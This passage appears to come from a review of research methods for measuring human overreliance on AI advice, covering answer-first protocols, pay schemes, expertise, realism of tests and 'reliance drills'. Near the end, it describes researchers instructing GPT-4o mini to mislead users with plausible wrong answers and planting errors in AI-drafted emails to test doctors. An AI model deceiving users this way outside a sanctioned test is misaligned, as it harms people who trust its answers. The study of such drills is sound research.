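A finding that the aid rates at 59% is almost as likely to be real as one it rates at 61%, but only the second gets a flag. One-step radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the flag's threshold and 48% of those just above it, while two-step radiologists reported 25% and 40%. The flag therefore seems to have made one-step radiologists more likely to report flagged findings and less likely to report unflagged ones. Some of the jump must have another cause, because it also appeared among two-step radiologists, who made nearly all their decisions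 before seeing any flag. Findings above the threshold may be easier to see.

The researchers then looked at accuracy on the findings with the most reliable answer key, those on which they expected radiologists to disagree least.

| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 96% | 94% |
| Aid wrong | 62% | 66% |

Two-step radiologists did better when the aid was wrong and worse when it was right, which matches the pattern of people sticking to their answers. If these differences are real, the two-step workflow improves overall accuracy only when the aid errs on more than a third of findings, and this aid was right on 94%. But the 4-point gain when the aid was wrong is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points. Even if every judgment were independent, a study would need about 1,100 wrong-advice judgments in each group to reduce the margin of error to 4 points.

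The two-step group showed little sign of extra thought, as radiologists in both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image. The two-step group said the aid had been useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the one-step group.

Some of the recorded first judgments may have been default answers that the radiologists never considered. Every finding started at "no", and the radiologists left about three quarters of the sliders for estimating a finding's likelihood at their starting value of 0%. They also saw only one image per animal, without its medical history, and knew that their answers would not affect any treatment.

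### Evidence from lay participants

Earlier studies with lay participants gave mixed results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) found that people performed better when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes this as an improvement in human-AI team performance, but Fogliato and colleagues call the gains marginal. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) ran a similar experiment and detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance.

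Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. As Kokje and colleagues point out, the paper combines the results of several designs, so it is hard to attribute the effect to any one of them, including answering first. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, had people judge simulated defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support reduced accuracy, particularly when it came before people made their own judgment. Both results concern wrong advice, so either sticking to a first answer or thinking harder could explain them.

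Anchoring itself is easier to demonstrate. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon. People rated each product after reading its description, again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading four of the reviews. Half of the participants read the reviews before the summary. When the summary came first, it moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points on a five-point scale in the direction it leaned, compared with about 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews moved people equally in either position.

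Part of this difference may be reasonable, because someone who has already read the reviews learns less from a summary of them. There is also no correct opinion of a dog leash, so the study can measure influence but not overreliance. Everyone rated the product before seeing either source, so the experiment tests the order of the two sources and does not test the effect of asking for a first judgment.

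Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27%. This suggests that researchers can't detect anchoring by asking people about it.

### When answering first increased overreliance

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people recruited online to one of the two protocols. Each of the 298 who finished saw records of 15 university students and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for every student and was wrong on four. Half of the participants also saw the three features that best matched the AI's prediction.

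The paper's abstract reports "no evidence that a 2-step setup reduces overreliance", but overreliance was significantly higher in the two-step group (p = 0.001). The odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step group. If 40% of one-step participants agreed with a particular wrong prediction, about 51% of two-step participants would have. Overall agreement with the AI was only about 3 points higher in the two-step group, a difference that was not quite significant. An increase of about 11 points on the four cases with wrong predictions, out of 15, would account for nearly all of that difference, so agreement with the right predictions probably changed very little.

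Spillner and colleagues use the looser definition of overreliance, which includes people who would have been wrong without the aid. Random assignment should make that group equally large under both protocols, so the looser definition cannot explain the difference between them. A greater weakness is that every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, so the effect could depend on something peculiar to the four students they concerned.

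Two-step participants took an average of 16.4 minutes to complete the study, compared with 13.8 for one-step participants. Two-step participants got 67% of their first answers right and changed their answer in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The researchers had instead expected participants who cared little about the task to overrely less in the two-step protocol, where they could simply keep their own answer, than in the one-step protocol, where they could simply accept the AI's.

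The protocol also reversed the effect of explanations on how much people said they trusted the AI. In the two-step groups, average trust on a five-point scale was higher with explanations (3.34) than without (3.20). In the one-step groups, it was lower with explanations (3.09) than without (3.25). A researcher who tested only one protocol would have been wrong to assume that explanations had the same effect under the other. There was no similar reversal in how often people followed the AI's predictions.

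### Face matching with delayed advice

Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with the face-recognition model described earlier, which was right on 92.5% of pairs. In each, they compared advice shown alongside the faces with a form of delayed help.

In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs and had to press a key to see the advice on half of them. They pressed it for 26.5% of those pairs. People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Having to ask made people less accurate on pairs the model got right and somewhat more accurate on pairs it got wrong, and the two effects cancelled out, although the second was not statistically significant.

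In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the model's decision, and on half of the pairs they could also request a rating of how similar it found the two faces. They requested the rating 12.6% of the time and followed the model less often when they did. The researchers conclude that people request advice when they are undecided and request a rating when they already doubt the advice. Because the advice was usually right, these doubts mostly lowered their accuracy.

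In the third experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs of faces without advice, 40 with the advice beside the faces, and 40 under a variant of the two-step protocol in which they answered first and saw the model's decision only if it contradicted their answer. Participants knew this rule. The researchers rotated the pairs so every pair appeared in all three conditions.

According to the paper, overreliance fell from 2.12% of all responses when people saw advice immediately to 0.9% when they saw it only after disagreeing with the model. But the first figure includes everyone who agreed with a wrong decision, while the second includes only people who switched to one. People whose first judgment matched the model's wrong decision never saw advice, and the paper counts them separately. The comparison looks different when the percentages are converted into numbers of responses.

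| | Advice beside the faces | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Model wrong (258 responses)** | | |
| Final answer matched the model | 73 (28%) | 97 (38%) |
| of which wrong from the start | not known | 66 |
| of which switched from right to wrong | not known | 31 |
| **Model right (3,182 responses)** | | |
| Final answer rejected the model | 192 (6.0%) | 138 (4.3%) |

Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that people who answered first ended up agreeing with the model's errors more often. They add that performance on wrong predictions looks better in the two-step variant once the 66 cases where the first answer was already wrong are left out. That comparison is unfair because the group that saw the advice straight away still includes people who would have been wrong without it. If there were also about 66 of them, the wrong advice added only about seven errors in that group,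 compared with 31 among people who answered first.

There are at least two possible reasons. A wrong decision displayed beside the faces may have made some people look again and correct a mistake of their own, which could not happen when no decision was displayed. Participants who knew the model would alert them to a disagreement may also have taken less care over their first answers. Comparing those answers with answers to the same pairs in the no-advice block would help separate the two explanations.

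The paper's general conclusion is that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increases underreliance. In the third experiment, however, people who answered first rejected right decisions less often than people who saw the advice straight away. Their odds of ending up agreeing with the model were about 1.4 times as high when it was right and 1.5 times as high when it was wrong. They agreed with the model more overall, but were no better or worse at recognising its errors. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% for immediate advice, which was not a significant difference.

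### Why the direction varies

Delaying advice seems to have reduced agreement with both right and wrong advice among the veterinary radiologists and in the experiment where people had to request advice. In the third face-matching experiment, the delay increased agreement with both. Spillner and colleagues found that agreement increased for wrong advice and probably changed little for right advice. None of these results shows that people rejected more wrong advice while accepting as much right advice as before, which would indicate better judgment.

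The direction may vary partly because some people hold their first answers more firmly than others. After a disagreement, the radiologists changed their answer 5% of the time, the people predicting graduation 35%, and those matching faces 44%. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people who diagnosed illnesses with a voice assistant changed their first diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the assistant contradicted it. The radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, had more reason to trust their own judgment than lay people judging strangers' faces or symptoms. Commitment to a first answer may therefore be strong in studies of experts and weak in most online studies.

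The effect reverses when the aid agrees. Participants in *What's the Difference?* changed only 1.2% of the diagnoses that the assistant confirmed, and spent an average of 2.7 seconds on the final decision, compared with 6.0 seconds after a contradiction. Confirmation seems to end people's thinking about a case, even if both they and the aid are wrong. A two-step study using the narrow definition leaves out cases where both are wrong, so it can report low overreliance while its participants make more errors than they would have with immediate advice.

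Better performance is also weak evidence of better judgment. Spillner and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found gains from the two-step protocol because it made people agree with the AI more often. If the AI is more accurate than its users, more agreement will improve average performance, even if people agree uncritically.

### Running the same cases three ways

To test whether asking for a first judgment changes reliance or only measures it, a researcher needs three randomly assigned groups that judge the same cases. The first group gets no advice, the second gets advice in the one-step protocol, and the third gets it in the two-step protocol. Both advised groups must see the same advice, right or wrong, on each case.

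The no-advice group provides a check on whether the two-step group's first answers are a true unaided baseline. Comparing the final answers of the two advised groups shows how much asking for a first answer changed the outcome. This comparison has to cover all trials, including those where the first answer matched the advice, because the one-step group gives no first answer that could be used to identify and exclude such trials.

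The researcher then compares the protocols separately for right and wrong advice. With two options, a simple measure of discernment is the share of right advice people end up agreeing with minus the share of wrong advice. In the invented example, one-step participants agree with 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a gap of 20 points. If asking for a first judgment makes people stick to it, the shares become 70% and 50%, and the gap is still 20. If it makes them think harder, the shares are 80% and 50%, and the gap grows to 30. The no-advice group's answers would match 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, also a gap of 20. In this example, one-step advice makes people more likely to give the aid's answer but no better at telling when it is right.

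The gap is misleading when people already accept nearly all correct advice, because that share can hardly rise further. Odds ratios, like those calculated for the face-matching experiment, are a better guide in such cases.

Even with this design, researchers can't tell which protocol shows people's "real" reliance. If two-step participants follow less advice than one-step participants, the cause could be that the one-step group anchors on the advice, that the two-step group commits to its first answers, or both. Whatever the cause, the one-step result is the relevant one for a hospital whose software displays its diagnosis with the scan.

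Each person should use only one protocol. In the third face-matching experiment everyone used all three, which let the researchers compare each person's results across protocols. But someone who has just judged 40 pairs before seeing advice may keep forming an opinion first when the advice appears immediately, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are. Analysing only each person's first block would avoid this problem but discard two thirds of the data.

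A researcher who can run only one advised group can still partly check whether asking for a first answer changes the result, by asking for one on a random half of the trials and showing the advice immediately on the rest. If final answers differ between the two halves, either when the advice is right or when it is wrong, asking first is changing behaviour. If they don't differ, the check is less conclusive, because participants may have carried the habit of answering first into the trials that didn't ask for it.

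## Choosing participants, incentives and stakes

The radiologists who changed their answers after 5% of disagreements and the online participants who changed theirs after 35% or 44% probably differed in more than training. An online worker who gets £2 for finishing twenty cases earns the same whether the answers are right or wrong, and can start the next paid job sooner by accepting the aid's advice without reading it. If a study finds that such workers follow most wrong advice, the payment scheme may explain the result.

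### What each payment scheme rewards

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 83 mention a base payment and 52 mention a bonus. Since 47 mention both, 36 mention only a base payment, though the review also gives this figure as 41, which doesn't fit its other totals. Eight don't mention incentives at all.

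This example shows how much the payment scheme matters. Suppose an aid errs on 4 of 20 cases. Checking a case takes 30 seconds, catches 80% of the errors and never leads a worker to reject correct advice. A worker who could earn £9 an hour elsewhere gives up 150p by spending ten minutes checking all 20. A worker who copies the aid gets 16 answers right, and one who checks every case gets 19.2 on average. The table excludes base pay.

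| Scheme | Earned by copying | Earned by checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee only | 0p | 0p | 0p |
| 10p per right answer | 160p | 192p | 32p |
| 10p per right answer, minus 10p per wrong one | 120p | 184p | 64p |
| 50p per right answer | 800p | 960p | 160p |
| £5 for more than 65% right | 500p | 500p | 0p |
| £5 for at least 90% right | 0p | 486p | 486p |

Only two of the six schemes make up for the 150p of time lost to checking. The usual alternative to flat pay is a small bonus per right answer, but here the bonus would have to be about 47p before participants earned more by checking.

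In this calculation, a penalty has the same effect as a larger bonus, because only the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer matters. But people may respond more strongly to a penalty if they dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Kaur and colleagues mention this possibility and warn that heavy penalties may discourage people from taking part.

A bonus for passing an accuracy threshold can unintentionally reward participants for copying the aid. One paper in the review paid $1 for taking part and another $5 for accuracy above 65%. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, anyone could collect that bonus by copying its answers without reading a case. Setting the threshold above the aid's accuracy gives people a strong reason to check its advice, and costs the researcher less than paying 50p per answer. But a threshold of, say, 90% gives no incentive to participants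 who think they can't reach it.

A prize for the best performers makes copying the aid a losing strategy, since everyone who copies gets the same score. But it gives most people little reason to try hard, because a £20 prize contested by 100 equally able participants is worth an average of 20p to each. Prizes also encourage gambling. A participant who expects to finish behind can overtake the leaders only by rejecting advice the leaders accept, so a contest may lead people to reject correct advice.

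Researchers can pay participants for reporting their confidence honestly as well as for answering correctly. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, medical students spread 100 percentage points over five possible medicines, and a quadratic scoring rule set their pay. In the simplest form of such a rule, someone who gives an answer a probability p loses (1 − p)² if it is right and p² if it is wrong. A person who is 70% sure loses 0.21 on average by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so they do best by reporting their true confidence. Researchers can then detect when wrong advice shifts someone's belief without changing their answer. Whether checking the advice is worthwhile still depends on the amount at stake.

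The most direct way to discourage copying is to pay extra for right answers on cases where the aid is wrong. Kaur and colleagues considered this for a trip-planning study but decided against it, because they wanted to observe how people rely on an aid and the bonus would have encouraged one way of relying on it. Paying for accuracy on all cases is more neutral, since it rewards accepting right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice.

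Flat pay can be appropriate when it resembles the incentives in the work being studied. A salaried clerk who processes claims with an aid earns the same whether an answer is right or wrong, and goes home earlier by accepting the advice. A researcher studying that clerk should first find out what consequences a mistake has at work and how much time and effort checking takes, then choose pay that gives participants a similar trade-off.

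### Experiments that changed the pay

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether a larger reward makes people check more. They recruited 114 people online and gave them large mazes and an aid that suggested an exit. Each person worked through half of the mazes for 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents, in random order. Half of the participants also saw the aid's path highlighted on the maze.

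People followed wrong suggestions less often when a right answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. The estimated difference is 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this is on the log-odds scale, as the size of the paper's other estimates suggests, someone who followed half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent would follow about 28% of them at 50 cents, with an interval of 19% to 40%.

The amounts explain why pay could matter so much. If the aid errs on 20% of mazes and a check always reveals the error, checking a maze earns an average of 10 cents at the high rate and 0.2 cents at the low one. At $12 an hour, the base rate in the researchers' other maze studies, those amounts are the pay for 30 seconds and about half a second of work. Even so, making the check easier by highlighting the path had a larger estimated effect (2.47) than raising the pay fifty-fold.

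Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to other studies. The researchers showed every participant both rates because people judge a reward against a reference point. Someone who has just earned 50 cents per maze may not bother with a maze worth 1 cent, so the gap could be smaller between groups that each see only one rate. The figures also use the looser definition of overreliance.

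In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) found that the way medical students were paid affected their accuracy less after they saw AI advice than before. They asked 120 students to choose medicines for 20 written cases, first alone and then with a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right about 74% of the time. Each case had one right medicine, but students could name two. One group earned 3 yuan per case whatever they chose. A second earned 2 yuan for naming one medicine and 4 yuan for naming two. A third was paid for accuracy, from 6 yuan for naming only the right medicine to nothing for naming two wrong ones.

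Before seeing any advice, students who earned more for naming two medicines did so on 58% of cases, compared with 24% in the flat-pay group. First answers included the right medicine on 56.3% of cases in the flat-pay group and 66.1% in the group with accuracy-based pay, although this gap did not hold up once the researchers controlled for ability and other characteristics. After the advice, the flat-pay group scored 77.3% and the group with accuracy-based pay 77.5%. Students who earned more for naming two medicines still did so more often, on 43% of cases, compared with 16% in the flat-pay group and 10% in the group with accuracy-based pay. In all three groups, students changed their answer to match the advice on 47% to 49% of cases.

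The aid therefore hid any difference in accuracy that pay had caused between the flat-pay group and the group paid for accuracy. A one-step study that compared only how often the two groups' final answers included the right medicine would have found no effect of pay. Flat pay can also hide overreliance under the narrow definition, because people who put less effort into their first answers start with fewer right answers for wrong advice to overturn. The adoption figures count right and wrong advice together, so they can't show whether pay made students better at telling the two apart.

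Wang and colleagues also gave students in a two-step study a reason not to neglect their first answers. A computer chose at random whether the first or second set of answers would determine the students' pay.

### Reporting the pay

Only 12 of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discuss how pay might have affected the results, and only five describe how the researchers explained the pay to participants. A bonus can't change the behaviour of someone who doesn't understand it. One of the five included a question about the reward in its comprehension test, which is an easy check to copy.

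The review recommends that papers report the purpose of the incentive scheme, the hourly base rate and the reason for it, the largest possible bonus, the formula that turns performance into money, and the mean and median payments. It also suggests asking participants, in the pilot and after the main study, whether the pay was fair and motivated them. Overreliance studies should also report what a participant would have earned by copying every answer from the aid, and how long that would have taken.

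Kaur and colleagues also point out that pay can distort comparisons between tasks. The trip-planning study paid 20p for every accurate response, however complex the task, and accuracy was lower on the more complex ones. Participants may have found those tasks harder, or they may have put in too little effort because harder work earned them no more. The same ambiguity arises whenever a study finds more overreliance on hard cases.

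### How expertise changes the result

Expertise changes how often people are right without the aid and how willing they are to override it. A comparison between experts and novices can give different results depending on which figure the researcher reports. In an invented example, the aid gives wrong advice on a case with two possible answers, and one in five people who had the right answer switch to the wrong one.

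| Per 100 people | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 90 | 60 |
| Gave up the right answer | 18 | 12 |
| Final answers matching the wrong advice | 28 | 52 |
| **Overreliance rate** | **20%** | **20%** |

Novices and experts are equally likely to abandon a right answer when the aid gives wrong advice. Novices appear to rely on the aid almost twice as much as experts on the looser measure, but wrong advice harms experts more in terms of the number of good decisions lost.

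#### Tutors and online participants

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a site for recruiting paid research participants. Everyone read a short lesson on how to praise students, then judged whether tutors' messages were effective praise. Each person judged 20 messages without help and 20 in each of four versions of an interface that showed GPT-4's labels. In each aided set, four of the 20 labels were wrong, and the first five were always right.

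When the interface showed only a label and the label was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time and Prolific participants 75.5%. Chen and colleagues call these figures over-reliance, but they include answers that would have been wrong anyway. Without labels, the two groups were wrong on 51.6% and 53.6% of the equivalent messages, so the wrong labels added about 14 points to the tutors' error rate and 22 points to the Prolific participants'. If no wrong label led anyone to the right answer, the wrong labels led tutors to miss about 30% of the answers they would have got right, and Prolific participants about 47%.

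The tutors also resisted correct advice. When GPT-4 was right, its label reduced their error rate from 25.1% to 20.6%, correcting about 18% of their mistakes. The Prolific participants' error rate fell from 22.3% to 13.4%, a correction of about 40%. The tutors seem to have been less willing to take any advice, rather than better at spotting errors. Because most of the labels were right, the tutors were less accurate overall than the Prolific participants (70.3% against 74.2%), although that gap could be due to chance.

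The two groups may also have differed little in expertise. Without labels, the tutors were right on 69.6% of messages and the Prolific participants on 71.4%, perhaps because the lesson at the start taught the Prolific participants most of what the task required. The groups also differed in age, averaging 22 for the tutors and 39 for the Prolific participants, and the paper's description of the participants omits what either group earned. The 7.5-point difference between the groups' increases in error has a margin of error of about 13 points if each person's scores with and without labels are unrelated.

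With a written explanation beside the label, the tutors' error rate on wrong labels rose to 75.0%, close to the other group's 79.7%. People who are sceptical of a bare label may be much less sceptical of an explanation, so a finding that experts resist wrong advice in one interface may not hold for another.

#### Strong students who lack confidence

Khanna and colleagues divided their medical students by ability and confidence. For stronger students with appropriate doubts about their answers, explanations raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. For weaker students who were sure of themselves, the benefit was about four times the harm. Different baselines partly explain this gap, because stronger students have more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes for the AI to correct.

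The paper calls its participants physicians, but they were students, and its "experts" were the stronger students. A student may know the textbook answer as well as a doctor does but have seen few patients for whom it failed.

#### Experienced quiz players

The 23 players in *AI, Take the Wheel* were experts at the task, with an average of 3.2 years of competitive quiz experience. They formed nine teams. Each team answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

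The study's headline figures are 1.7% for being misled and 3.9% for missed chances to be helped. The 1.7% is about 11 of the 666 questions that teams first answered correctly, but the AI side confirmed the team's answer on 604 of those. On the other 62, the AI side conflicted with the team's answer, and teams gave up the right answer eight times, or 12.9%. The 12.9% is the figure to compare with other studies, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%, and the range could be wider because the same teams contributed repeatedly.

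There is a similar split within the 3.9%. When teams were unsure of their wrong first answer, they failed to take up a correct AI answer only 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% when they were confident in it. Teams were unsure of most of their wrong first answers, so the low overall rate mainly reflects players who recognized the gaps in their knowledge. Knowing more did not make teams better at using the AI, and some strong teams ignored too much good advice.

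Several features besides expertise could explain these low rates. Players decided in groups of up to three, they took part mainly because they enjoy competing, and only the top three teams in each tournament won gift cards. They could also learn which AI systems to trust, and over the rounds they became better at choosing between conflicting AI answers. No group of novices answered the same questions, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of these other features.

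### Stakes that money cannot reproduce

No bonus reproduces the prospect of harming a patient, facing a lawsuit or losing a licence. In the medicine-choice experiment by Wang and colleagues, every decision produced a donation to a charity for children with leukaemia and cancer, and the donation was largest when the student named only the right medicine. These donations were at stake in all three groups, but the flat-pay group gave fewer right first answers. This is weak evidence that the donations did not replace a personal stake in being right.

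Liability can increase overreliance as well as make people more careful, so laboratory studies without real stakes may not exaggerate overreliance. If a hospital asks for a written reason only when a doctor overrides the aid, following it is less work and easier to defend afterwards. A doctor there might follow more wrong advice than the same doctor in a study with nothing at stake.

It is easier to make participants accountable in the laboratory than to make them liable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants working with an automated aid made fewer omission and commission errors if they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

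The effect may not extend to professionals. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), holding professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Professionals who already answer for their work may gain little from being held accountable in an experiment.

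Researchers can add accountability by telling participants that they will have to explain a few randomly chosen decisions to an expert afterwards, and then holding those interviews. Participants should expect questions about the quality of their decisions, because if they expect questions only about why they departed from the aid, they have a reason to follow it. Including a group that expects no interviews lets researchers measure how much the expectation changed participants' decisions.

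### What carries over between populations

Wrong advice has lowered accuracy among students, online workers and professionals, so researchers do not need to test in every group whether the effect exists. The size of the effect is sometimes similar across groups too. In the résumé experiments by Cecil and colleagues, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of students and personnel staff by similar amounts, but without advice the staff were no more accurate than the students. Where professionals know much more than lay people, as in radiology, results from lay people are a poor guide to professionals' rate of overreliance.

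Comparisons between interfaces are more likely to carry over from study participants to other people if anyone can do the check that the interface supports. A highlighted path through a maze helps because tracing a line takes no training. An explanation that cites drug interactions helps only readers who know the drugs, and may mislead others. Researchers should test such explanations on the people who will use them. They should also measure how much correct advice those people reject and how firmly they hold to a first answer, because both seem to vary with how much people trust their own judgment.

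A compromise is to run the full experiment online and give the same cases to a smaller group of professionals. If 40 professionals each see six pieces of wrong advice and can answer 80% of those cases correctly on their own, they have 192 chances to overrely. An overreliance rate near 25% would then have a margin of error of about 6 points, or somewhat more because each person contributes several answers. That is precise enough to show whether an online group's rate of 50% applies to professionals. The sample is too small to compare two interfaces among the professionals, because with 20 people on each, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

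## Making the test resemble real use

An experiment can recruit professionals and still not resemble their work. An insurance clerk might consult an aid twice a day, between phone calls, on claims she finds difficult. In a typical study she would judge dozens of similar claims in a row, see advice on every one and encounter several errors in the advice within half an hour. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, argues that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks, and that this has separated it from practice.

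### Fifty cases in one sitting

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven tasks from seven earlier papers that found overreliance. Participants judged between 20 and 50 cases per task, with a median of 32. Someone who consults an aid twice a week would need about four months to judge 32 cases.

The researchers suspected that some of the overreliance that studies report occurs because long series of tasks tire people. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five, with a classifier's prediction shown above each biography. One group did all 50 in a single session. The other did five at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. One prediction in every five was wrong, and the researchers counted any agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance, which is the looser definition.

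In the single-session group, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from 47% in the first five cases to 60% in the last five, while the time people spent on a case fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Splitting the series into short sessions did not reduce overreliance. One analysis found more overreliance in the split group, but it treated the average for each block of five cases as a separate data point, although the same 47 people supplied all of them. A comparison between people found no significant difference. Participants complained about having to come back ten times, so the short sessions may have been no less tiresome than the long one. The experiment shows that people put in less effort as a series goes on, but it can't show whether they were tired or had come to trust the classifier.

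A long series probably exaggerates how often occasional users follow wrong advice, though it may suit people who process similar cases all day. Researchers can correct for this by giving each participant about as many cases as they would handle in one sitting at work and recruiting more people. This is expensive, because shorter sessions yield fewer wrong predictions per person. Zhang's 47 participants saw 470 wrong predictions in total, and collecting as many with only five cases each would have taken 470 people. Researchers who can't afford that can at least report overreliance block by block, as Zhang and colleagues did.

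Errors also come much closer together in a laboratory. Zhang's participants encountered one about every two minutes, whereas an aid that is wrong on 5% of cases and gets two questions a day makes one mistake every two weeks, so users have time to forget the last one. Noticing errors tends to make people more vigilant, so closely spaced errors counteract the effect of a long series. Placing one or two errors in a short session reduces both effects.

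### Compulsory and voluntary advice

In most experiments, participants see the advice whether or not they want it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants wrote essays and reports, and had to click a button labelled "AI Assist Me" that produced a plan and then a draft based on it. The researchers planted errors in some plans and carried each error over into the draft. Everyone received the same plans and drafts, so the researchers could compare different ways of prompting people to check them. Because participants had to use the tool, the experiment couldn't measure how many would have chosen to.

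When people can choose whether to use an aid, they use it only some of the time, as in the reasoning puzzles and the face-matching task described earlier, and they tend to use it when they are unsure. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice on 1,000 cases that people would get right alone. If the advice always appears and people follow it 30% of the time, it causes 300 errors. If they consult the aid on only 400 of those cases and follow it half the time, it causes 200. A test that always shows the advice would therefore overstate the total harm by half, but understate how readily people follow advice they have asked for.

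A more realistic experiment offers the aid alongside other sources, such as a search engine, and records which ones people use. The researcher then compares everyone who had access to the aid, including those who never opened it, with a group that had no access. Blanchard and colleagues list a trivia study along these lines, which measured whether people took a model's answer or looked the answer up themselves.

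They also point out that users of an organisation's chatbot are usually trying to get something done, and that people in ordinary conversation seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Asking participants "Is the AI right?" prompts them to judge, so it probably makes an experiment understate overreliance. Experimenters can avoid this by asking for a finished product, such as a report or a booking, and checking whether the aid's error remains in it.

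Real users can also check an aid in ways that experimenters rarely allow. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), an interview study of software engineering students, one participant who was stuck and short of time checked an AI's answer by asking a different AI model. Blocking other tools in the laboratory removes this check, which could raise or lower overreliance, because a second model may catch the mistake or repeat it.

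### Other work and long acquaintance

Most online participants have no other task during the session, so they probably seem more careful than they would be at work, judging by the flight-simulator studies. Researchers can add a second task from the job, such as answering messages, and set a deadline. The second task has to compete for attention at the moments when checking would help, because a task that can wait until afterwards changes little.

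The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) wrote its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for EU institutions. The checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that people who supervise automated decisions should have no other tasks while doing so. A single-task experiment is a fair model of an office that follows this rule.

Laboratory participants have usually used the aid for only a few minutes, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. People who have used an aid for a year may have stopped checking it, or may know exactly where it fails. Long use can also change what they can do without it. Some of the students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* relied on AI to write their code at the start of the project, and later understood the code so poorly that they depended on AI even more to fix it.

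Under the narrow definition of overreliance, such a loss of skill can look like an improvement. Suppose the advice is wrong in 100 cases, and someone who would get 80 of them right alone gives up a quarter of those right answers, making 20 overreliance errors and 40 wrong answers in all. If a year of relying on the aid reduces their unaided score to 40, and they still give up a quarter of their right answers, overreliance errors fall to 10 while wrong answers rise to 70. A researcher who tests existing users should therefore report their unaided accuracy as well as the overreliance rate, and ideally measure unaided accuracy again after some months. The EDPS also suggests testing staff periodically without the system.

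### Reliance drills

Researchers can avoid many of these distortions by testing people while they do their jobs. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into the AI advice their staff receive and see whether staff reject them. They compare these drills to phishing tests, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails. An internal team or hired specialists could run the drills. Their main example is a hospital where an AI system drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails.

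1. **Choosing the error.** The investigators decide what to alter. The mistake must not be too obvious, but it must be serious enough that following the advice is worse than what the doctor would have done alone. For the emails, they suggest a small but medically important error. Where speed matters as well as accuracy, managers have to judge how bad a quick answer can be before a slower, correct one is better. If they can't set that threshold in advance, they can plant errors of varying severity.
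2. **Assessing the risk.** An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic, and a drill in a training room is the safest. Hunter and colleagues would let the choice depend on how confident the investigators are that they can stop a drill before it does harm. The email software could block sending during a drill, and doctors with an urgent message could suspend drills altogether. Some settings, such as nuclear command, are too dangerous for live drills.
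3. **Running the drill.** In about one email in a thousand, the system instructs the model to include the error. The investigators record whether the doctor tries to send the email, and flag those who do as possibly over-reliant.
4. **Checking for harm.** The investigators correct any damage, watch for anxiety and low morale among staff, and hold a debriefing so that nobody concludes that the AI is useless.
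5. **Responding to failures.** A doctor who misses the error hears about it immediately. Someone who keeps failing might take a course on checking methods. If many people fail, the organisation can add safeguards or, in the extreme case, remove the AI.

The model can produce the errors itself, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Hunter and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to mislead the user. It then gave a wrong answer, with a plausible reason, to an exam question about heart sounds that it usually answers correctly.

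A drill has no unaided baseline, so a doctor who would have made the same mistake without the aid also fails. This matters little for routine emails, where doctors rarely make serious mistakes, but it would matter a lot for students.

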